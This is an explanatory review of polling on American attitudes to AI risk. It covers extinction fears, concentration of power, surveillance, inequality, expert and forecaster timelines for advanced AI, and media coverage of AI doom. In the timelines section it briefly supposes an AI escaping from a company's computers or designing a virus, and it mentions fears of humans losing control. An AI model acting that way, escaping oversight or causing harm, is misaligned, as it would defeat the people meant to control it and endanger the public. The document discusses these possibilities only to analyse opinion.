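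There is weaker evidence that people worry more about their electricity bills than about extinction from AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed building an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents gave electricity costs as one reason. About 47% of all adults therefore opposed a local data centre and cited electricity costs, compared with the 33% who see a high risk of extinction. But the poll gave opponents three reasons to choose from, and extinction wasn't one of them.

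The two Annenberg waves offer better evidence that local problems affect public opinion separately from fears about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% between spring and summer 2026. Over the same months, people became no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. A campaign against a data centre can therefore gain a lot of support without the public becoming more afraid of AI itself.

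Some people will call almost any disaster likely, which is another reason for caution. An earlier YouGov poll asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of people thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. The figure was 70% for nuclear weapons, 67% for world war and 25% for an alien invasion. Since a quarter of people said this about aliens, the 27% in The Argument's poll can't all have a settled belief about AI.

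### What people say without prompting

An open question is a better test of whether people have thought about a danger, because they have to bring it up themselves. In a YouGov study in April 2026, an AI interviewer began by asking 1,184 American adults what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies. One in five raised what YouGov called "long term existential risk", compared with 29% who talked about jobs and 12% who talked about the environment and local communities, a category that included energy use.

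That share is surprisingly high for a danger that people supposedly consider only when a pollster names it, but it probably overstates the fear of extinction. The category also included AI as a weapon and changes in who holds power. The example YouGov printed comes from a man who said AI might affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, which isn't obviously a fear. People could also raise as many topics as they liked in a conversation of up to twelve questions. Everyone had agreed to talk to an AI, so the sample isn't representative of the country, as YouGov points out.

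YouGov's 20% can't be compared directly with the 3% of AI researchers who named existential risk in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey. Those researchers could name only one worry, and their answers were sorted into much narrower categories. If YouGov had asked for a single worry, its figure would surely have been lower.

### Whether people have thought about it

The Rutgers researchers gave people 12 statements about AI and asked which were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users averaged 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. So most people's opinions about advanced AI can't be based on much knowledge of how it works.

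But uninformed opinions can still be stable. If people were making up their answers on the spot, they would often answer differently a few months later. Among the 1,241 people who took part in both Annenberg surveys, the two answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent and 0 would mean unrelated. Their answers about how often they had used AI in the past month were about as steady, with a correlation of 0.66.

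The expected-impact calculation used only 1,089 of those people, presumably because the rest answered "not sure" at least once. Including them would make opinion look less settled. Annenberg also didn't ask about extinction, which most people have had less reason to think about than AI in general.

Polls suggest that people who know more about AI or use it more often are more likely to worry that it will cause human extinction, so the fear doesn't seem to come mostly from people who have never considered AI. In a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024, 36% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. In YouGov's earlier poll on causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity,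 compared with 37% of those who never used them.

The Rutgers quiz gives reason to doubt people's own ratings of how much they know. These results show that concern is associated more with interest in AI than with expertise. They are still evidence against the idea that people answer "concerned" mainly because the subject is new to them.

### Change over time

Several polls have asked YouGov's question about AI causing the end of the human race in the same words, so their results can be compared. In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in a smaller poll that November by YouGov (2023), and 36% in the late-2024 survey. Without the later polls, this decline would suggest that the fear was a passing reaction to ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023.

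Concern has since risen again, mostly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern grew from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Unless moderates have become much less worried, overall concern must now be higher than in 2023.

Other polls also find Democrats more wary of AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Democrats who are confident in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in summer 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%.

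Some of this change is probably a reaction to Donald Trump, who opposes slowing AI down and has called warnings about it a hoax. Nothing about the technology obviously makes it more dangerous to liberals than to conservatives. On unfamiliar subjects, people often adopt the views of politicians they trust or oppose the views of politicians they dislike. If that happened here, a president from another party could shift public opinion again.

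Democrats and Republicans differ less on whether to regulate AI than on how worried they are about losing control of it. In the summer 2026 Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, and most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should make sure AI stays under human control.

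## How worried the public is about who gains power through AI

In early 2026, 76% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effect on government surveillance, 70% about its effect on corporate power and 57% about its effect on economic inequality. These figures come from YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), an opt-in survey of 2,177 adult citizens run from 18 February to 1 March. YouGov asked "How concerned are you about the effects of technology on the following?" and showed each person 15 subjects chosen at random from a list of 25.

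Polls often merge these three worries under headings such as "Big Tech" or "power", but a person can hold one without the others. For example, someone may want the government to break up Amazon but support police use of facial recognition to identify shoplifters, while someone else may distrust every government database but not object to a founder making billions.

YouGov's question covers all technology, so some respondents were presumably thinking of phones or social media. Other polls have asked about AI itself, but many of them have a sponsor with an interest in the results.

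### Technology companies

Slightly more voters now see Big Tech than big government as the greater threat to the country's future. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters in which 52% chose Big Tech and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 35% chose tech companies and 58% chose the government. The pollsters drew the 2026 sample at random from a national voter file and interviewed voters between 12 and 15 June.

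The 5-point lead could be due to chance, because the margin of error on the gap between two answers is about 6 points in a sample of this size. The 28-point swing since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance. Some of it may come from people who had no view before, since about 7% chose neither answer in 2019 and about 1% did in 2026. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House can't explain the swing.

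Fox News gives no figures for the party differences. It says Republicans and independents were split over whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat, so most of Big Tech's lead must have come from Democrats. Very conservative voters chose big government by 11 points.

As Fox News describes it, the question doesn't mention AI, and respondents have to choose between the two threats, which is awkward for anyone who thinks they work together. In a poll reported in Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026), 49% of registered voters thought Trump was carrying out a pro-Big Tech agenda in his AI policies. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, helped produce the poll.

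When YouGov asked Americans whom they trusted to use technology responsibly, 47% trusted technology companies a great deal or somewhat, and 37% trusted the US government. This is compatible with the Fox News result, because how threatening an institution seems depends on its power as well as on how much people trust it.

Napolitan News Service (2025) asked the most direct question about AI and corporate power. In its online survey of 1,000 registered voters in July 2025, 59% said AI gives more power to the tech companies that create it than to the people who use it. Someone can believe this without being worried about it.

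People seem suspicious of AI companies' motives. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026, in which "big majorities" thought one reason AI companies were encouraging people to use AI was to gain more power for the companies themselves. Smaller majorities also saw scientific and medical progress as a reason.

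The strongest figure is that 71% of Americans think Big Tech companies have too much power, while 2% think they have too little. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reports this result from a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults in July 2026. The Little Tech Association paid for the survey, and its members, such as Yelp and Proton, would gain from limits on their larger rivals. The question was also about the companies' power in general rather than power gained through AI, though fewer than one in five respondents trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI.

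In that survey, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies, 3% opposed it, and 29% took neither side, which suggests that many people haven't thought much about remedies.

### Governments that watch people

Americans' objections to AI surveillance depend heavily on who is watching whom, and why. Rocco, in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that 76% were concerned that AI tools "could enable unprecedented government surveillance of American citizens". The poll was for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. But in March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% supported the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes" and 44% opposed it.

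Neither wording is neutral. "Unprecedented" and "American citizens" suggest an abuse, while "security" suggests a benefit, and many respondents probably assumed the military would be watching foreigners. Opposition also differed by age in the Quinnipiac poll, at 58% among Gen Z adults and 36% among baby boomers.

A third poll supports the idea that people care most about who is being monitored. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) surveyed 1,003 adult citizens from 15 to 18 June. It found that 75% considered it acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of suspected terrorists, while 24% considered it acceptable to monitor that of US citizens.

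In the same survey, YouGov asked how concerned people were that the government could use surveillance powers "to target political opponents or suppress dissent", and 40% were very concerned and 32% somewhat concerned. This is the question closest to what specialists mean when they worry about AI and authoritarian rule, but it doesn't mention AI, so it measures concern about a danger that AI could make worse rather than concern about AI. A quarter of respondents said they had at some point held back a post or message because the government might be monitoring it.

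Worries about government can lead the public to side with AI companies. A Data for Progress poll for the campaign group Demand Progress found that 66% of voters, including 52% of Republicans, thought the government should not be able to force those companies to give it unrestricted access for analysing citizens' personal data. Many people who think technology companies are too powerful may therefore also want them to be strong enough to refuse the government.

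### Who gets the money

About half of Americans expect AI to make economic inequality worse. The best recent figure comes from the October 2026 ABC poll, in which 54% saw a high risk of this.

Two other polls gave similar results for slightly different questions. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 51% of US adults thought AI would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, 7% thought it would narrow the gap and 25% weren't sure. In an Ipsos survey for the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, 51% of American workers thought widespread use of AI at work would only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers.

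These answers are predictions and don't always express worry. A nurse may expect hospital owners to gain most from AI and still think she will be better off with it. The Ipsos question also leaves out anyone without a job, and Pew's question about countries doesn't measure what people expect to happen to wealth within their own country.

For some people, though, money and power are the same worry. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026) reports that young Americans in focus groups were concerned that AI was shifting power and control from workers and job applicants to employers. For people in that position, having no other job to go to is a bigger threat than a billionaire's wealth.

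### The Clearer Thinking study

One small study asked the same people about all three worries and about losing control of AI. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, reports on 403 people in the United States who took part in October 2025. The team recruited them through its own platform, Positly, so the sample was opt-in.

Participants rated 16 possible concerns, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("Not at all concerned") to 4 ("Extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, and authoritarian control third. The study defined authoritarian control as regimes or powerful entities using AI for "pervasive surveillance, manipulation, and suppression of freedoms on a massive scale".

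Of the 13 lower-ranked concerns, only job losses, in fourth place, had a confidence interval that overlapped with any of the top three. Authoritarian control therefore probably worries people like these participants more than concentration of power (fifth) or inequality (eleventh). But Travis M. calls the gap small, and every item except the suffering of AI systems had an average rating above 2, or "Somewhat concerned". Participants who worried about one danger seem to have worried about most of them.

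The gap between authoritarian control and concentration of power may partly reflect how concrete their descriptions seemed. The description of authoritarian control includes a real case from China, where facial recognition in a crowded stadium led to an arrest. The one for concentration of power involves a hypothetical company with a billion AI workers.

Demographics explained very little of how concerned people were. A statistical model that included each person's age, gender, education, income, class, politics, religion and several other traits accounted for only 8% of the variation in average concern across the 16 items. Women and spiritual people tended to be slightly more concerned, and political views made no clear difference overall.

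The 8% applies to concern about AI as a whole, including deepfakes and chatbot relationships, so it doesn't show that every group is equally worried about power. Conservatives were somewhat less concerned about inequality, with a correlation of −0.22, but not noticeably less concerned about authoritarian control or concentration of power. A study of 403 volunteers could also miss differences in the country as a whole. Larger polls in 2026 found liberals more worried than conservatives about AI causing extinction.

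### Power compared with loss of control

Comparing a figure about power from one poll with a figure about loss of control from another can give the wrong answer. In YouGov's survey, 70% of respondents were concerned about corporate power, but only 41% were concerned about technology ending the human race. Quinnipiac's September poll found 73% concerned about human survival, and comparing that with YouGov's 70% would suggest that Americans worry slightly more about extinction than about corporate power.

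Differences in wording, sampling and date between surveys can easily be larger than the gap between two worries, so it is safer to compare answers from a single sample, which three surveys make possible.

| Survey | Worries about power | Worries about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Travis M., rank out of 16 | Authoritarian control 3rd, concentration of power 5th, inequality 11th | Ceding more and more control to AIs 7th, superintelligence 13th |
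| YouGov, very or somewhat concerned | Government surveillance 76%, corporate power 70%, inequality 57% | Extinction caused by technology 41% |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, "high risk" | Inequality 54% | People unable to make their own decisions without AI 62%, extinction 33% |

In all three studies, people were less worried about the extreme form of losing control than about any of the dangers involving power. In the Clearer Thinking study, however, only authoritarian control worried people clearly more than superintelligence, because the lower ratings were so close. The specialists in the Delphi study, by contrast, rated concentrated power and misaligned AI about equally.

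The public seems at least as worried about a milder loss of control, in which people gradually hand over decisions to machines, as about inequality. This worry ranked above inequality in the ABC poll and about level with it in the Clearer Thinking study. So the claim that ordinary people care about billionaires and not about losing control of AI is right only if "losing control" means extinction.

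The superintelligence item in the Clearer Thinking study is also an imperfect measure of that extreme form. Its definition calls the scenario "hypothetical", which may have lowered the ratings. Its description also mentions one person using a superintelligence to control the entire world, so some participants may have been thinking about a person gaining power when they gave their rating.

Survey questions that make people choose between AI risks add little evidence about how worried they are about who gains power. The Foundation for American Innovation article says that voters lean towards economic disruption as the bigger worry when they have to choose between that and AI falling out of human control. But it gives no percentages, and widespread job losses could be very disruptive without giving anyone more power.

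### Whether the worry is really about AI

People may worry about AI and power because of something they have noticed about AI itself, for example that it could let a company manage without its staff. Or they may already distrust large companies and the government, and so distrust AI as they do anything else those institutions control. *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La*, a commentary in Talking Points Memo, discusses the second possibility. It points out that very few people are making the decisions behind the AI boom, and raises the question of how much of the hostility to AI is "anti-oligarchic sentiment".

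There is good evidence of older distrust. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) cites a December 2021 poll by Axios and the Illinois Institute of Technology, taken almost a year before ChatGPT came out, in which three-quarters of respondents said tech companies were too big. When YouGov asked about surveillance without mentioning AI, 72% were concerned about the government targeting opponents, close to the 76% in the campaign group's poll about AI tools. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but we would expect a larger gap if AI made surveillance much more frightening.

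Many people also seem to like AI more than they like the companies that own it. In the Little Tech Association's survey, 72% of respondents had used AI in the past three months, and more than three in five of those users reported a positive experience, according to Axios. But few respondents trusted Big Tech to manage AI.

Trust in how businesses use AI has not steadily fallen as AI has become more capable. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust would probably have fallen throughout this period if people were increasingly seeing AI as a new and dangerous source of corporate power.

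There is some evidence that distrust of the few companies that dominate AI isn't the only reason for the public's low opinion of it. In YouGov's technology survey, 44% thought AI's effects on society had been negative and 29% positive. The same companies dominate much of computing and the internet, yet 76% thought the effects of computers had been positive and 66% said so of the internet. But 53% thought the effects of social media had been negative, so people may be judging AI by their experience of Facebook. The ratings also cover every effect of AI, including lost jobs and fake videos.

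The swing in the Fox News poll fits either explanation. Chris Anderson, a Democratic pollster who helps run it, thinks AI is making voters reconsider "where power resides". He may be right, but Fox News gives figures only for 2019 and 2026, so most of the change could have come before ChatGPT, perhaps because of arguments about privacy or social media. When voters in the same poll described their feelings about AI, apparently in their own words, none of the listed categories was about power or wealth. The closest was "potential for abuse", at 3%.

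Older distrust therefore probably accounts for most of the worry about companies and surveillance, though AI may be giving people new reasons for it. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of a sample whether "technology companies" have too much power and the other half whether "AI companies" do. Polls from more countries would also help, because the polls on power described here are all American and can't show whether people who trust their government and largest companies would still worry about how those institutions might use AI.

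## How soon researchers, forecasters and the public expect advanced AI

Worries about losing control of AI, or about who gains power through it, are often about systems more capable than today's, so it matters when people expect those systems to arrive. In AI Impacts' latest survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date was 2098 when researchers were asked about every occupation instead of every task, according to Portfolio.

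A journalist could accurately quote either year, or 2027 from the forecasting website Metaculus, and each would give readers a very different idea of how soon to expect advanced AI.

### AI researchers' forecasts since 2016

AI Impacts has asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in all four of its surveys. Respondents estimate when HLMI will be feasible, even if no one uses it. They assume that science continues without major disruption, so their estimates exclude delays from events such as a war that stops research.

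| When researchers answered | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The first three rows come mainly from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. An early report on the second survey, Grace's *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gives 2059 instead of 2060, probably because of rounding.

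The expected date for advanced AI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37 mostly because six years had passed. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and the expected date moved 13 years earlier.

Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these dates were less than ten years away to begin with, so they had less room to move.

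Because researchers gave the 2042 forecast at the end of 2024, it takes no account of anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026.

### Asking for a year or a probability

AI Impacts asked about timing in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent to one of them. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest estimated how likely HLMI was within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

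In 2023, people who supplied years put the 50% point 17 years away (around 2040), while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away (around 2057). The two groups should have held much the same views, so the wording must account for most of the difference. People may be reluctant to give a high probability for any fixed date, but willing to name a fairly close year when the question already gives the 50%. The mention of fifty years may also have made a long wait seem more normal.

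This 17-year difference is bigger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift is still good evidence that researchers changed their minds, because AI Impacts used both versions in both years. Even the slower version's 2023 estimate of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

The published year also depends on how the analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. For example, if someone gives HLMI only a 30% chance within fifty years, the analysts have to extrapolate from the curve to estimate when that person would reach 50%.

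2047 is the year by which researchers give HLMI a 50% chance on average, which doesn't mean that half of them expect it by then. If three researchers gave it a 90%, 40% and 20% chance by 2047, their average would be 50%, but only one of them would think it more likely than not.

### Every task or every occupation

The other wording effect is much larger. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which AI Impacts calls full automation of labour. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, about 70 years after the date for machines doing every task.

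This gap is hard to make sense of, because a surgeon's job consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do the surgeon's job too, or come very close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

One possible reason is that, just before answering, respondents had estimated dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. Someone who has just pictured a judge or a priest may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. The question about occupations also left out the instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted.

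The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the gap more simply, saying that full automation requires deployment in the economy as well as capability. But the question included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored it.

Grace and colleagues also used a third method. They asked researchers how much of the progress towards human-level performance in their own area had happened during their careers, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, although a projection for one area of AI leaves out whatever proves hardest to automate.

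### Forecasting panels and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates than AI Impacts' latest survey, although its panel answered more than a year afterwards, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an AI system on sale to the public that meets two conditions:

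- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

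The median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying the 80% chance of agreement this century by the 50% chance that it would come by 2050 gives an overall chance of about 40% by then. The overall chance would reach 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

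Forecasters on Metaculus expect AI to pass their tests much sooner. On 26 October 2026, their median date was 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and 8 November 2030 for the first "general" AI. They were very uncertain about the second date, and the middle half of their forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

Both questions depend on whether one system can pass a list of tests. For general AI, the list includes robotic skills such as assembling a detailed model car. Under Metaculus's rules, if people disagree about whether a system has passed the weaker version, the person who wrote the question and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The answer is then the date the system was first described in public, which may be long before the vote. This explains why a quarter of the probability in the October forecast for weakly general AI fell before 23 September 2026, which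 had already passed. Some forecasters evidently think a qualifying system may already exist.

Metaculus forecasts for advanced AI have moved both earlier and later. The Decoder once reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the community's forecast in early 2020. In February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* showed October 2027 for weakly general AI and July 2032 for general AI. By June 2026, those dates had moved later, to June 2028 and February 2033. Over the next four months, the date for general AI moved more than two years earlier.

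Some AI safety researchers shortened their timelines again in November 2026, after the research organisation METR published a report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the report concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check it. Mother Jones quotes several people who now fear disaster within a year or so, including the AI 2027 scenario's lead author, but adds that even in this community, most people expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

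### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The best evidence that forecasts depend on how advanced AI is defined comes from people who answered more than one question. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, 20 years earlier than the same panel's date for AGI. By comparison, experts and superforecasters differed by only three years on when AGI would arrive.

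In October 2026, the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online using a looser definition of AGI, as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of those surveyed, 22.3% said AGI already exists and another 24.3% expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The sample is too small to represent the field, but the result shows how easily news stories can cite researchers whether they report that AGI is already here or that it will arrive in 2050.

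Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put HLMI at 2042, while the institute's experts put AGI at 2050 or beyond, even though HLMI looks harder to reach. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones like wiring a house, and machines must do them more cheaply than people. The institute's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost five times as much as a human.

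Some of that difference may arise because the institute requires most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, and agreement could take years. The rest probably comes from who answered each survey and how the questions were asked. The RAND review finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about both timelines and risk.

The most worried forecasters are often predicting a different milestone from HLMI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, sees a substantial chance, though below 50%, that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. AI could do that long before it can do physical work such as wiring a house, which HLMI also requires, so his forecast is compatible with HLMI arriving in 2042.

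### What the public expects

The public seems to expect slower progress than experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the eight-hour software tasks, the median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Portfolio reports that in an earlier comparison from the same panel, the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of the forecasts.

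The groups made similar forecasts for the near future. Asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, the public gave a median of 3 hours, experts 3.4 and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

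*How fast is AI going to develop?*, by Klement, summarises another study, in which Karger and colleagues (2026) asked 401 members of the public, along with economists, AI experts and superforecasters, about three scenarios for AI by 2030. The public and the AI experts were somewhat more likely to expect rapid progress, while superforecasters leaned towards slower progress. People may find it easier to believe a vivid scenario than to name an early year for a technical milestone that most of them have never heard of.

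The institute's public sample is weighted to resemble the US population, but it consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, so it may not capture what less interested people think. A forecast date for software tasks also doesn't show when people expect human-level AI or superintelligence.

National polls reveal little about when the public expects advanced AI, because most of their questions are about how fast AI is moving, not when it will reach a given level. Most people told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, but someone could think that whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or never. Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll gives a rough hint about dates. Most of the people who thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within fifty years apparently didn't expect it to happen within ten.

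### Why an early date need not mean more worry

The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe by a given year depends on how likely it is to arrive by then and how dangerous it would be. Suppose Clara thinks advanced AI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. David thinks it has a 20% chance of arriving by 2040, but a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of catastrophe by 2040 of 0.9% for Clara and 6% for David. David therefore has more reason to worry than Clara, even about the years before 2040, although he expects advanced AI much later.

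Metaculus forecasters are more like Clara. They expect general AI around 2030, but 168 of them put the chance of humans being extinct five years after AGI at 1%. That figure is somewhat suspect because nobody would be left to reward a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction. It also excludes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control.

The three groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel show a similar pattern:

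| Group | Eight-hour software tasks | Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 70% |
| Experts | 2030 | 58% |
| Public | 2037 | 42% |

The groups that expected faster progress were also more optimistic. Three groups are too few to show a general pattern, and a question about AI's overall impact doesn't measure fear of extinction. But AI Impacts' surveys also suggest that shorter timelines don't necessarily make people more afraid. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while their average estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome fell.

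Clara and David assume in their calculations that AI would be equally dangerous no matter when it arrived, which many people would dispute. If engineers need 15 years to learn how to control very capable systems, AI that arrives in 2030 is much more dangerous than AI that arrives in 2050. Mowshowitz takes this view, and says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if built in 2027. Someone who thinks AI will be easy to control has much less reason to care about the date.

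How fast people expect AI to improve after it reaches human level also matters, because someone who expects HLMI soon but slow progress afterwards may think there will be time to notice and fix mistakes. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median chance of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and 60% within thirty years. Metaculus forecasters expect a much shorter gap, with a median of about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence.

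Different worries also depend on different dates. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. The later date matters more for worries about jobs, while the earlier one matters more for worries about losing control, because an AI could escape from a company's computers before any customer had used it.

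Serious harm from AI could also come before AI reaches either milestone in AI Impacts' surveys. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' announcement of its 2023 results argued that AI could kill everyone without ever being able to do every task or every job. For example, a system could design a virus without being able to fold laundry. AI could also be used for surveillance before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists.

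## Does the news play these risks down or up?

News articles about the harms of AI mention lost jobs, faked content and invasions of privacy much more often than human extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sampled English-language news from 27 countries between 2022 and 2024 and found that about 7% of such articles mentioned existential risks. Readers may consider that share too small or too large depending on how likely they think extinction is.

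Counting articles can't settle that disagreement, because nobody has established what share of coverage these risks should get, but it can test more specific complaints, such as the claim that reporters mostly repeat what companies tell them. The newest articles in these counts date from October 2024, well before the 2026 incidents involving AI agents.

### The case that coverage plays the risks down

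In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein said that people from AI laboratories and government kept telling him AGI was "really about to happen". They expected it within two or three years. In *Q&A* (2025), a Columbia Journalism Review interview, Camille Bromley connects his warning with similar ones from other journalists. Kevin Roose, a Times technology columnist, wrote that what is happening in AI is "bigger than most people understand". Casey Newton, another technology journalist, had already argued that sceptics play down AI's abilities at their own risk.

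These journalists can argue that ignoring AGI would be a worse mistake than preparing readers for it unnecessarily, which would only waste some attention. If newspapers ignore AGI and it arrives in 2027, voters and governments will have had no time to decide who should own it or how to keep it under control.

Bromley suggests that journalists may dismiss AI by reflex because, as writers, they don't want to believe it could replace them. Max Read, the technology critic she interviewed, adds that anyone who has worked in news for twenty years has watched technology money upend the business twice, first through investment in digital media and then through the push into online video, and that both left it worse off. Read also wants believers in AI to explain why the grand promises about cryptocurrency failed and those about AI won't.

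But Read doesn't think journalists have underestimated AI. He points out that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest American newspapers aren't sceptics, and that the Times has done a lot to drive the latest excitement. Roose probably hears from many people on social media who call AI a scam, so he could easily overestimate how sceptical journalists are. Read also objects to the term AGI because, he says, it has no agreed definition and journalists who announce its arrival help AI companies raise money.

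Whether the news understates how soon AGI will come depends on which forecast we compare the coverage with. Klein's sources may know about systems that the public hasn't seen, but many of them also have careers or finances that depend on fast progress. A reporter who gave the 2042 date from AI Impacts' latest survey would sound complacent to Klein's sources but reasonable to many other researchers. It's too early to tell which forecast is right, because the three years from Klein's column don't end until March 2028.

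### The case that coverage exaggerates doom

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that in the months after ChatGPT's launch, the media presented AI as something that would either save everyone or kill everyone, and gave far more attention to the second possibility. Less dramatic possibilities got some coverage but prompted much less debate. Her examples include the June 2023 cover of Time, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted in "humanity", and a headline about evil robots rising up "like the Terminator".

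She thinks the main reason is that frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian writer reported that his newspaper's article on worst-case scenarios for AI had five times as many readers as the one on best-case scenarios. An essay about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it appeared. Reporters gave her other reasons. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, said that praising a company holds nobody to account, which is a large part of what the news is for. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica thought a lifetime of films about AI takeovers had prepared everyone to expect one.

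Weiss-Blatt also complains that journalists leave out who is behind the warnings. Many come from people in effective altruism or the overlapping rationality movement. The rationality movement is an online community devoted to better reasoning, and its leading figures see advanced AI as a threat to humanity. She says three very rich donors made possible hundreds of organisations focused on this threat, and that news stories rarely mention them. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

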